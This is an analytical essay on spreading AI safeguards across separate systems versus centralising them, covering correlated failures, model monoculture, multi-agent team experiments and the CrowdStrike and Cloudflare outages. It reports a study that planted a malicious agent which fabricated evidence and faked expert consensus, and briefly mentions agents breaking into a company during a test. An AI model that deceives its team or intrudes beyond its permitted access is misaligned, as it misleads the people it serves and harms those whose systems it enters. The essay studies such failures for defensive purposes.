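In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the social scientist Herbert Simon (1962) gave a good explanation of containment. He called a system nearly decomposable when its parts interact strongly within each module and weakly, but not negligibly, between modules. Each module behaves almost independently in the short run, but in the long run its behaviour depends on the combined effect of the others.

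Simon illustrated the value of modules with a story about two watchmakers, which the University of Colorado's lecture notes *Chapter 8* summarise. Tempus and Hora both make watches of 1,000 parts, and phone calls keep interrupting them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten units into a bigger one, then joins ten of those to make the watch. This takes 111 assemblies per watch, but an interruption ruins only the assembly he is working on. If each attempt to add a part has a 1% chance of interruption, Tempus needs about 2.3 million attempts to finish a watch and Hora needs about 1,200.

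Inside a hospital, the nurses, doctors, patient records and triage assistant affect one another all day. Hospitals may be linked to each other only by a few transferred patients and a monthly report. A bad setting in the triage assistant can therefore disrupt one emergency department within an hour without affecting the next hospital for days. Staff can use those days to find the fault. If they don't, patients whom the first hospital handles badly will eventually fill beds in the others.

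Ecologists have studied the same idea in living networks. *Networks as tools for defining emergent properties of microbiomes and their stability*, a review of microbial networks, found that nearly all the relevant studies linked modularity with stability, although most of them were about soil. However, in *Spatial compartmentation and food web stability*, Mougi (2018) modelled a food web and found that compartments helped less than ecologists had thought. The web became much more stable when species migrated between its subsystems at a moderate rate. A similar effect is plausible among hospitals, since one whose AI assistant has failed will recover sooner if its neighbours can take some of its patients.

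Modules also have a disadvantage when nothing goes wrong. Kashtan, Parter and colleagues (2009), in *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity*, simulated networks that evolved in several different places. Modular networks evolved when local populations occasionally died out. Without these extinctions, the networks became non-modular and usually very well suited to their own location. A health ministry that has gone ten years without a serious failure may likewise see separate systems as wasteful.

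### When five safeguards beat one, and when they don't

If *n* safeguards fail independently, each with probability *p*, the probability that all of them fail is *p*ⁿ. The probability that all of them hold is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Safeguards, each failing 5% of the time | All fail | Most fail | At least one fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
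| 3 | 0.01% | 0.7% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.1% | 23% |
| 9 | Under 0.000000001% | 0.003% | 37% |

Separation helps when harm requires every safeguard to fail, and hurts when one failure is enough. If a patient comes to harm only when five separate checks all miss an urgent message, the "all fail" column applies, and five checks are far better than one. If five hospitals each keep a copy of the same confidential database, a thief needs to breach only one, so the last column applies and five copies are much worse than one.

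The middle column covers decisions by majority vote. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* that if agents make independent errors and each does a little better than chance, the vote's error rate falls exponentially towards zero as agents are added. All these results depend on independence. Five hospitals that run the same base model may share its errors, so they may have much less protection than five independent safeguards would provide.

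The five triage assistants are a mixed case. If each has a 5% chance of a serious failure in a given year, the region has a 23% chance of at least one failure, compared with 5% for a single shared assistant. But a failure of the shared assistant affects every patient, while a failure of one local assistant affects about a fifth of them, so on average 5% of patients are exposed either way. Separation replaces a rare disaster with more frequent, smaller accidents. This is better if losing all five emergency departments at once is more than five times as bad as losing one, which it probably is, because patients would have nowhere else to go.

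When agents work on separate parts of a task and any uncaught error ruins the whole, dividing the work but checking it centrally can be better than dividing both. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a theorem for this case. If a central hub catches a share *d* of the errors, each part's chance of failure falls from *p* to *p*(1 − *d*). For five agents with a 5% error rate, a hub that catches 80% of errors cuts the chance of overall failure from 23% to about 5%.

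### Different eyes and different attempts

The same two formulas describe detection. Suppose that five hospitals each have a 40% chance of noticing a fault in a product they all use. If they notice independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. But if each also raises a false alarm in 5% of months, the regulator will get at least one false alarm in 23% of months. A regulator that withdrew the product at every alarm would soon anger the hospitals and leave them without it.

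More observers help only if they have their own evidence. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) compared how three layouts of AI agent teams coped with deliberately disrupted communication. Flat teams, which had an extra direct route for information, were more resilient than teams arranged in a chain or a hierarchy. Their advantage was small when the disruption came before the extra route had received the necessary evidence. Similarly, five hospitals that all rely on the vendor's monthly summary will miss whatever the vendor leaves out.

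To learn from varied attempts, people also need results they can interpret. Simon's example in the Colorado notes is a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A burglar trying combinations at random faces 100¹⁰ possibilities. If each dial is faulty and clicks at the right setting, the burglar can solve one dial at a time and needs about 500 tries. Hospitals that each change one thing and publish the result are in a similar position to the burglar who hears the clicks. If each changes ten things at once, they may learn that one hospital did better without learning why.

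A central body could run such trials too, and would probably design them better, but separate groups can try things a central body would never have approved.

### The argument against a single chokepoint

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a prominent case for resilience in AI policy, which means improving society's ability to withstand harm wherever it comes from. The Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) contrasts this with nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. Governments might do that by licensing developers, restricting chip exports or banning models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is close to subsidiarity because they would usually place control at the lowest possible level, closer to users and the organisations that deploy AI than to governments and model developers.

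Their follow-up essay, the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), argues that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on one chokepoint. It fails if somebody leaks a model, a rival state trains its own, or a breakthrough makes training cheap. Nuclear controls were somewhat enforceable because bombs require enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that the best restrictions could delay wide access to a capability by only a few months.

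They would rather strengthen defences at the many points where an attack can still fail. Someone who gets a chatbot's help with a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous substances. For cyberattacks, they recommend paying people who report software flaws and testing the security of schools, hospitals and power grids.

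These two examples fit different formulas. A bioweapon attack must get past several obstacles in a row, so each extra obstacle multiplies the protection. A hacker who wants to break into any one of 100 hospitals, each with a 5% chance of failing, succeeds more than 99% of the time. Since it is almost certain that some hospital will fail, resilience against hackers has to mean containment and recovery.

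The multiplication also weakens the contrast between resilience and restriction. If limiting access to a model stops half of would-be attackers, it halves the remaining risk however many obstacles come later. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, since they say restrictions might help in the short run by giving defenders time. They mainly object to making restriction the principal defence, because keeping it effective would require ever more government control over research and publishing.

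They also admit a serious weakness. Resilience requires "polycentric governance in which many decision makers work harmoniously together", which they call a tough sell in the United States, where accumulated vetoes and procedures slow the government down. A distributed defence can also depend on several steps that must all succeed. A warning about a new attack, for example, protects a hospital only if Congress has funded the warning system, an agency sends the warning, and the hospital acts on it. If each does its part 80% of the time, the warning protects the hospital about half the time.

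Narayanan and Kapoor also concede in the 2025 essay that releasing models openly and having several competing regulators would help if AI develops like earlier technologies, but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They still recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects their view that advanced AI will spread slowly, and predicts a profound jump in capabilities. If that is right, a few months' delay at a chokepoint could be very valuable, because thousands of hospitals cannot rebuild their defences quickly.

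Their argument about hacking is also a little dated. They argued in May 2026 that defenders had already coped with automated tools that find flaws far faster than people can. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The incident makes the argument from older tools less reassuring, though it does not show that attackers have gained a lasting advantage.

### What happens when one agent in a team goes bad

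Experiments on teams of AI agents provide some measured evidence, because researchers can corrupt one agent and compare different team layouts. In *MedSentry*, Chen, Zhen and colleagues (2025) created 5,000 medical requests with disguised harmful intent and tested teams of five GPT-4o agents. They then replaced one agent with a malicious one that invented citations, fabricated evidence and pretended that experts agreed. Another AI agent scored the teams from 0 to 90 for medical ethics, judging both the first 100 tokens (roughly 75 words) and the whole answer.

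| Layout | How agents share information | Fall in score, first 100 tokens | Fall in score, whole answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decentralised | Directly with one another | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| Layers | From one layer to the next | 3.2% | 4.5% |
| Centralised | Through a leader | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| Shared pool | Through a common store | 8.7% | 9.6% |

The decentralised teams did best, but on whole answers they beat the centralised teams by less than one percentage point. The difference was much clearer in longer discussions. After three rounds, the malicious agent had lowered the centralised teams' scores by 17% to 19% and the decentralised teams' scores by 2% to 3%.

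The shared-pool teams did worst although they had no leader either, so the lack of a leader cannot be what protected the decentralised teams. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) also treats shared memory as a major danger, because a poisoned entry can influence many agents and is hard to undo. This fits Simon's account, in which the strength of the links matters more than the number of modules.

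Part of the decentralised teams' advantage may come from how they were scored. The scoring agent judged a centralised team by its leader's verdict but a decentralised team by its whole conversation, in which four honest agents could dilute the malicious one's contribution.

An earlier experiment ranked the layouts differently. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) planted one faulty agent in each of six existing team designs and tested them on programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat teams and 23.7% in chains. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in hierarchical teams to the agent at the top, which could compare several versions of an answer.

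But the faulty agent in the hierarchical teams was always a debater or a solver, never the judge or critic who had the last word. One of the two flat designs had only two agents, so a single faulty agent made up half the team. The experiment shows that a sound centre can catch a subordinate's mistakes, but it does not test what happens when the centre is faulty.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) tested this by planting errors in either a central manager or an ordinary worker. In LangGraph, a widely used framework, an error planted in the manager caused the whole system to fail every time, while an error from a worker spread only if the manager adopted it. The two experiments are therefore compatible, because a central agent can stop other agents' errors from spreading even though its own errors can make the whole system fail.

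The broadest comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), tested 260 combinations of model, task and layout. It estimated that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose agents worked alone, 7.8-fold in decentralised teams and 4.4-fold in centralised ones. These figures measure extra work caused by poor coordination, not failed tasks, which rose by only about 10% to 30%. When agents worked alone, the program joined their answers together without comparing them, so their poor result is evidence against separation without checking, but not against independent votes.

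No arrangement of agents was best at every task. Compared with a single agent, decentralised teams did 9.2% better at searching the web, while centralised teams barely improved. On financial analysis, centralised teams did 80.8% better and decentralised teams 74.5% better. Every kind of team did much worse than a single agent at planning tasks in which each step depended on the one before.

These agents all worked together on one task, which makes them more like the staff of one hospital than like five independent hospitals. The experiments support limiting what a bad member can reach and having someone compare answers. They give little direct evidence that communities with their own AI systems would withstand a large failure better than a country with a single system.

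### What separation costs

Separate groups duplicate work. If all five hospitals test the same assistant for the same faults, four of the tests may add little. But central coordination also adds overhead. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the overhead compared with a single agent was 58% for agents working separately, 263% for decentralised teams and 285% for centralised ones, so most of it came with coordination, whether centralised or decentralised.

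Skill will also vary. Suppose four hospitals each have a 2% chance of failing and the fifth has a 17% chance, which keeps the average at 5%. The chance that at least one fails by accident stays at about 23%, but a hacker who can tell which hospital is weakest will start there, with odds more than three times as good as the average suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor list schools, hospitals and small government agencies among the places that are under-defended now. A central minimum standard, or shared security staff, would help most in these places.

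Separate systems also take longer to all make the same change. If each hospital independently has a 90% chance of installing an urgent correction within a week, there is only a 59% chance that all five will have installed it by then, and almost no chance that 100 hospitals would. Agents have a similar problem. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) found that decentralised teams tended to stall because agents were waiting for each other, whereas in centralised teams the hub's checks gradually stopped matching what the workers were doing.

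A single central system could install the correction everywhere overnight, but it could install a harmful update just as quickly. The hospitals could reduce both dangers by having one install each update a day before the rest and agreeing in advance who can order an emergency correction for all five.

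## How shared models, settings and standards make separate systems fail together

Five separate triage assistants protect a region better than one only if they fail at different times and for different reasons. Even assistants with different owners and rules can share a base model, default settings or a safety test. Anything separate systems have in common is a shared configuration. A fault in it can cause correlated failure, in which systems fail together more often than they would if they were independent.

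In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) use the term "monoculture collapse" for when agents built on similar models all fail on the same inputs. They were writing about one organisation running many agents. The objection to bottom-up governance is that unrelated organisations can fail together in the same way.

### Six things that separate owners can share

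Suppose each of the region's five hospitals buys its AI assistants from a different vendor and writes its own rules for staff. A single fault could still reach all five hospitals in at least six ways.

| Shared layer | Example of a fault | How it reaches all five hospitals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | The model underrates chest pain in older women | All five vendors built on the same model, so every assistant inherits the error |
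| Default settings | The model rates a case "can wait" unless it is very sure of danger | No vendor or hospital changes a setting that it has never noticed |
| Policy text | A template policy forgets patients on blood thinners | Each hospital copies the template and changes little except the name |
| Update channel | The model company sends out a faulty file at night | Every assistant installs it before the day staff arrive |
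| Safety test | The standard test has no messages from people who write poor English | Every assistant passes, and every hospital takes the pass as proof of safety |
| Legal standard | The law accepts any assistant that a nurse can override, even if no nurse has time to | Every hospital adds an override button and drops costlier safeguards |

A faulty update usually does visible damage quickly, but a gap in a safety test can last for years because people rely on the test to detect problems.

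A change in the law can also disrupt many systems together, even if the law contains no mistake. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), on insurance for AI agents, points out that one appeal ruling that widens liability can raise losses for many otherwise independent customers at once. After such a ruling, all five hospitals might switch off their assistants in the same week.

Sharing a base model, which sits at the bottom of the table's chain, has the widest effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a few models now support applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can spread across several sectors. It adds that models from different developers may have the same weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways.

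### The arithmetic of a common cause

Reliability engineers often describe shared faults with a simple model. Each of *n* safeguards fails with probability *p*. A share β of those failures has a common cause that disables every safeguard together, and the rest occur independently. The probability that all *n* fail is then about

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance of the common cause, and the second is the chance that every safeguard fails independently. The table uses *p* = 5%.

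| Safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β = 0.01 | All fail, if β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.29% | 0.70% |
| 3 | 0.013% | 0.062% | 0.51% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.05% | 0.50% |
| 10 | Practically zero | 0.05% | 0.50% |

If one failure in ten has a common cause, five safeguards all fail together about 0.5% of the time, some 16,000 times as often as independent safeguards would. Going from three safeguards to ten barely reduces this risk, whereas halving β, the share of failures with a common cause, halves it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for fleets of financial agents, finding that redundancy reduces only the risk specific to each agent.

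A different formula covers votes and averages. If the errors of any two reviewers have correlation ρ, then *n* reviewers provide as much evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Fifty reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.3 therefore count as 50/15.7, or about three. As *n* grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so a million such reviewers would still count as only 3.3. A regulator that hears the same reassuring answer from fifty hospitals may have learned little more than it would from three.

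### Where the worry about monoculture began

Farmers who plant a single crop can lose all of it to one disease. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) applies that comparison to many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, and shows that this reliance can do harm even without a shock that makes them all fail together.

In their model, two firms take turns, in random order, to hire one person each from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. Its own recruiter would rank the candidates independently and might spot a good one whom the algorithm had ranked too low.

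Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this loss can outweigh the gain in accuracy if two conditions hold. First, when two equally good rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top choice must still be better on average than its second choice. Second, a firm must do better when its rival ranks less accurately. Under these conditions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the recruiters and that each firm would rationally adopt, even though the two firms would hire better people overall if neither used it.

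In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) divide how often every system fails the same person by how often this would happen if the systems failed independently. For example, if two systems each fail 10% of people, chance alone would lead both to fail the same 1%. If 4% of people are failed by both, the ratio is 4.

Bommasani and colleagues expected that systems with shared components would fail the same people more often. Shared training data reliably had this effect on three datasets, but a shared base model (also called a foundation model) did not always. How developers adapted the model mattered a lot. Outcomes were more alike when developers left the model fixed and trained only a small final layer than when they retrained the whole model. A hospital that only writes new instructions for a base model also leaves the model fixed, so it will probably keep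 most of the model's blind spots. However, the models in the study were much smaller than today's.

Raghavan has since become more sceptical about part of the worry. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) call the comparison with crops too quick and doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that some people are shut out everywhere. Others have argued that monoculture can help job applicants on average, since about as many people get hired and those with several offers can choose among them. This defence is reasonable in hiring, where one applicant's rejection leaves a place for somebody else, but it does not apply to safety, because no other patient gains when five assistants miss the same heart attack.

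### Different models, similar mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether models from different companies really differ. They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, against 33% by chance, and 42% of the time on the second, against 13% by chance.

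The causes differed between the leaderboards. On the first, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13.5 percentage points more often, while coming from the same company added only two points. On the second, a shared company and a shared architecture each added about seven or eight points, and higher accuracy added about five. Errors in the answer key could explain some of the effect of accuracy, because good models that gave the right answer would all be marked wrong in the same way. Such errors would not explain the effect of a shared company or architecture.

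Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate job applications and simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not all of these rejections were mistakes, but applying to 20 employers clearly gave applicants far fewer than 20 separate chances.

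Later work mostly agrees that capability draws models together. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which studied AI agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker models from the same company. Panels of AI judges show the effect on voting:

| Panel | Judges | Count as |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) | 9 | 2.2 |
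| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) | 10 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* (2026) | 21 | 2.6 |

All the judges in the nine-judge panel were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. These panels are still useful, since the 21 judges in *SynthAVE* did better together than any one of them did alone. But they did much worse than 21 independent judges would have.

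Experiments that deliberately change the model give stronger evidence about causes. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports on 18,000 missions in which one AI agent handed its work to another, all scored with fixed rules. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed in 90% of the missions where at least one failed. Giving the second agent a different model reduced this overlap significantly, and it made no further difference whether that model came from another vendor. Bad handoffs could explain part of the 90%, but they less easily explain the drop when the model changed.

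Systems can also fail together without sharing a model. In *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained two different kinds of program to rate the severity of attacks on a computer network. One combined 500 decision trees, and the other compared each new case with the most similar old ones. On 82,332 test records, each program was wrong a little under 20% of the time. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8% of records. Both were in fact wrong on 13.4%, or 3.53 times as many. The programs had learned from the same data and used the same 30 features of each record, which McDonnell and colleagues think explains the overlap.

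That multiple depends heavily on how common errors are. With an error rate near 20%, even two programs that always failed together would do so only about five times as often as independent programs. If each program erred just 1% of the time, with the same correlation that produced the 3.53 figure, joint errors would be about 62 times as common as under independence. The 3.53 figure would therefore be wrong for rare failures, which are usually the ones that worry safety regulators.

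McDonnell and colleagues focused on systems that call a human when two programs disagree. But 57% of the system's errors occurred when the programs agreed, so no human would have been called. Strengthening one program raised its accuracy slightly, but the two then disagreed less often (13.8% of the time instead of 15.3%) and their errors became more correlated. These changes were tiny on a second dataset, about hospital readmissions, so the claim that better programs leave more shared errors undetected needs more testing. It is still relevant to escalation, because a federation that acts only when its members disagree will miss errors they all share.

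These experiments suggest that a β of 0.1 is optimistic. Fitting the simple formula to the two network programs gives a β of about two thirds, and fitting it to Bhardwaj and colleagues' same-model pairs gives more than 0.9. With *p* = 5% and β = 2/3, five safeguards all fail 3.3% of the time, which is not much better than one safeguard.

### One file, many owners

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a small file to Windows computers running its Falcon software. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), it released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Computers that received the file in those 78 minutes began to crash. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that about 8.5 million were affected. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many ran critical services.

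CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that the file required the software to check 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20, and the attempt to read the missing one crashed Windows. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value in the 21st place. CrowdStrike also had a separate program to check such files before release, but it was built on the same mistaken assumption that the software would supply 21 inputs, so it approved the file.

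CrowdStrike released new software versions in stages, starting with its own computers, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. Neither precaution covered files like this one, so a hospital that had chosen to stay a version behind could receive the faulty file at the same time as everyone else.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects the traffic of many websites, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. It uses an AI model to classify visitors as people or bots, and every few minutes it sends all its machines a new file listing the traits the model uses. Cloudflare (2025) reports that a change to database permissions filled this file with duplicate entries. The file doubled in size and exceeded the 200-trait limit of the software that handled traffic, which then crashed. Visitors to unrelated websites saw the same error page.

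At first the database sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack. Core traffic was mostly back to normal by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the trouble began.

Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software that day, and this diversity limited the damage but did not prevent the failure. Both versions failed because they read the same file. The new version returned errors, while the old one kept traffic moving but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked likely bots turned away real people. Customers on the old version who did not use the scores noticed nothing.

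### Why a federation cannot avoid sharing

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare could send one file to everyone because their customers wanted fast protection from new attacks. A federation of hospitals has equally good reasons to create shared parts. Its members can compare incident reports only if they define an incident in the same way, and a regulator can set a minimum requirement only by writing one text for all of them. But every common standard is also a shared configuration, so the standards that let local rules add up to safety on a larger scale also give local systems new ways to fail together.

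This is a difficulty for subsidiarity, and giving up common standards would not remove it. If hospitals had nothing in common, nobody could pool their reports, and they would never find the fault that appears once in 50,000 messages. A federation can instead choose carefully what to standardise. A bad shared reporting form makes it harder to learn from accidents, but the assistants keep working. A rule such as "catch at least 95% of urgent messages" lets hospitals reach the target in different ways, whereas a rule that names one filter and its settings makes every hospital depend on that filter.

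Shared mistakes are also easier to correct when a standard is a floor rather than a ceiling. If the common rule leaves out patients on blood thinners, one careful hospital can add a check under a floor, notice the difference and warn the others, but under a ceiling no hospital may add the check, so the mistake stays in place everywhere.

Safety tests are the hardest part to diversify, because vendors improve whatever the test measures. A federation could keep a common core of test cases so that results stay comparable, and require each hospital to add cases from its own patients. Adding cases takes staff time, and a small hospital may have few unusual ones.

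### When sharing is safer

Defenders of shared parts reply that a single component can get far more testing than five separate ones, and that one correction can repair it everywhere. Suppose five separate assistants each fail with probability *p* = 5%, and one shared assistant would fail with probability *s*. The shared assistant exposes fewer patients to a failure on average whenever *s* is below 5%. By the formula, it also makes a region-wide failure less likely whenever *s* is below β*p*. That limit is a demanding 0.5% if β is 0.1, but 3.3% if β is two thirds.

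The case for separate systems weakens as the systems become more alike. Five assistants that all run on one base model may cost five times as much to maintain and still give the region little protection against losing them all at once. The hospitals should then either make the assistants substantially different or openly share one and test it properly.

Pooling data is especially useful for rare conditions. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies whether one dataset can produce several models that do not all fail on the same case. When errors come from random choices made during training, retraining with new random choices can make the models fail on different cases. But if the data contain nobody from a particular group, every model may fail that group, and more training on the same data will not help.

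If a condition affects one patient in 10,000, a training set of 10,000 records has a 37% chance of containing no patient with it. If five hospitals each train an assistant on a separate set of that size, the chance that all five sets lack the condition is 0.7%, but on average nearly two of the five assistants will have been trained without an example of it. If the hospitals pool their 50,000 records, the chance that the condition is missing is still 0.7%, but otherwise all five assistants can be trained on it. Sharing data is better for this kind of error, although a false record in the pool would also reach all five assistants.

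A central operator can repair every system at once only if the faulty systems can still receive the fix. Cloudflare stopped the bad file, sent out a good one and restarted its software, and most traffic recovered. CrowdStrike withdrew its file after 78 minutes, but this did not fix computers that had already crashed, and it took until 29 July to bring about 99% of them back online.

### Different base models

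Hospitals could reduce shared errors somewhat by using different base models. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. At those correlations, five assistants would count as 1.6 independent ones if they came from one family and 2.1 if they came from five. The gain is worthwhile but small for the trouble of managing five suppliers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also found that changing the model family, the style of instructions or the random starting point of training did not eliminate shared errors.

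Software written by AI has much the same limit. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports an experiment in which five programs written by different models voted on each answer. Voting improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had been independent.

A different model is probably most useful as a second check. Suppose a hospital's main assistant errs 5% of the time. If a copy of the same model checks its work and their errors correlate at 0.9, both are wrong 4.5% of the time. If a weaker model with an 8% error rate does the checking and the correlation is 0.3, both are wrong 2.2% of the time, about half as often. Few hospitals would choose the weaker model unprompted, since each prefers the most capable model it can get. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* describes this as a collective action problem.

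Governments could use their purchasing power instead. prue (2025), in *AI in Government*, recalls that from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Department of Defense required at least two plants to be able to make each critical chip, and proposes something similar for the models and hardware that agencies use. A second source protects better against losing a supplier than against a design flaw, because two plants that make the same chip will reproduce the same flaw. Similarly, backup AI providers, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says most application developers already keep ready, help when a model stops answering, but nobody switches to the backup when the main model gives confident wrong answers.

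### Slower updates

Both companies decided to release such files in stages. CrowdStrike now sends them to larger and larger groups and lets customers choose when to install them. Cloudflare acted after a second outage, on 5 December 2025, interrupted 28% of the applications on its network for about 25 minutes. In *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare admitted that it had tested software in stages but let settings changes spread worldwide within seconds. In May 2026, Cloudflare (2026) announced that it had extended staged release to most settings changes. Its machines now also keep the last working file if they cannot read a new one.

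The programme itself led to another outage in February 2026, which began when Cloudflare made a change to replace a risky manual task with a safer automatic one (Cloudflare, 2026). Staging also raises a question of fairness, because somebody has to receive each change first. For one of its main systems, Cloudflare starts with non-paying customers. Hospitals in a federation could take turns going first, so that the same patients do not always bear the risk.

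Staged release catches crashes much better than it catches quiet errors. In the earlier example, 400 clinics each receive 5,000 messages a month and use an assistant that misjudges one message in 50,000. If four clinics try an update for a day, they will handle about 670 messages and have roughly a 1% chance of encountering the error. They would need about seven and a half months to have a 95% chance. All 400 clinics together would need just over two days, but patients at every clinic would be exposed. For errors this rare, testing before release and pooling reports afterwards matter more than the size of the first group.

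Releasing changes in stages also delays urgent corrections. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare had both skipped the stages because attackers move quickly, and Cloudflare still allows some changes to skip them. A first stage of perhaps an hour would have caught both faulty files, since each did its damage within minutes.

### Measuring instead of assuming

No hospital can tell by itself whether its assistant makes the same mistakes as other hospitals' assistants. A regulator could give every assistant the same difficult cases and count how many all of them miss. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* recommends such audits of correlation across all the systems in use, alongside tests of individual models. Under subsidiarity, the task suits a higher level of governance, and each hospital could still choose its own assistant.

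The regulator could then certify the whole group without assuming that its members fail independently. When all five assistants miss a case, any two of them have missed it too. So if two particular assistants miss the same case at most 0.5% of the time, all five miss the same case at most 0.5% of the time.

Bhardwaj and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general method. They measure how often different combinations of agents succeed together, then calculate the lowest overall reliability consistent with the results, allowing for sampling error. Without these joint measurements, the guaranteed reliability can be zero. If each of a task's four stages succeeds 75% of the time, the stages might all fail on different occasions, in which case the whole task would always fail. In one four-stage system, adding four measurements to the original ten raised the guaranteed reliability from about 25%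 to 41%.

They also warn against guessing the pattern of dependence and fitting it to the data. If the guess is wrong, more data only makes the regulator more confident in the wrong figure.

Certificates based on observed joint failures will support much weaker claims than calculations that assume systems fail independently. If two assistants are never both wrong on the same case in a representative sample of about 600, the regulator can be 95% confident that they fail together in no more than 0.5% of cases. For five assistants, assuming independence gives a joint failure rate of one in three million. The regulator would need nearly ten million cases without a joint failure to confirm that rate directly.

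## Which risks need a central authority

A central regulator should compare the errors of every hospital's AI assistant, but it is less obvious which other decisions should be centralised along with that task. The decentralisation theorem, published by the economist Wallace Oates in 1972, gives a partial answer. According to the theorem, letting each place choose its own policy leaves people at least as well off as any uniform policy would, provided that people in different places want different things, one place's choice hardly affects the others, and central provision would be no cheaper.

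### Two communities and one rule

Suppose two communities each set the strictness of an AI rule on a scale from 0 to 10. One wants 2 and the other wants 6, and a community's loss is the square of the distance between the rule it gets and the rule it wants. If each sets its own rule, neither loses anything. A uniform rule of 4 gives each community a loss of 2² = 4, or 8 in total, and any other uniform rule gives a larger total. The uniform rule is worth having only if it prevents more than 8 of spillover harm. This threshold rises quickly with disagreement. If the communities wanted 1 and 9, the best uniform rule would have to prevent more than 32.

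Suppose the rule sets how much homework help a school chatbot may give. Towns disagree, but one town's leniency barely affects pupils elsewhere. If the spillover harm is 1, a uniform rule causes a loss of 8 to prevent a harm of at most 1, so the towns should decide for themselves.

Suppose the rule is instead about testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The communities may disagree just as much, but an attack could kill people in both, and in places that had no say. If the expected harm under a lax rule is 1,000, the uniform rule is worth having even if it prevents only 1% of that. People who think central chokepoints are brittle would dispute how much harm the uniform rule prevents more than how bad an attack would be.

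A floor does better than a uniform rule in this example. If the centre requires a strictness of at least 4, the first community loses 4, but the second stays at 6 and loses nothing. The total loss is half that under the uniform rule, and the floor prevents at least as much harm. *Tobin Meets Oates* finds something similar for public services when people care about what others receive. For a relevant range of preferences, a central minimum that local governments could exceed was more efficient than the other systems the paper analysed.

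A central government could in principle avoid the drawbacks of uniform rules by writing a different rule for each place. Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, argues that this is unlikely because central officials rarely know what people in each place want and face strong political pressure to treat everyone equally. He recommends assigning each service to the lowest level of government whose territory contains both its benefits and its costs. That territory is roughly the town for the school chatbot and may be the whole world for the weapons model.

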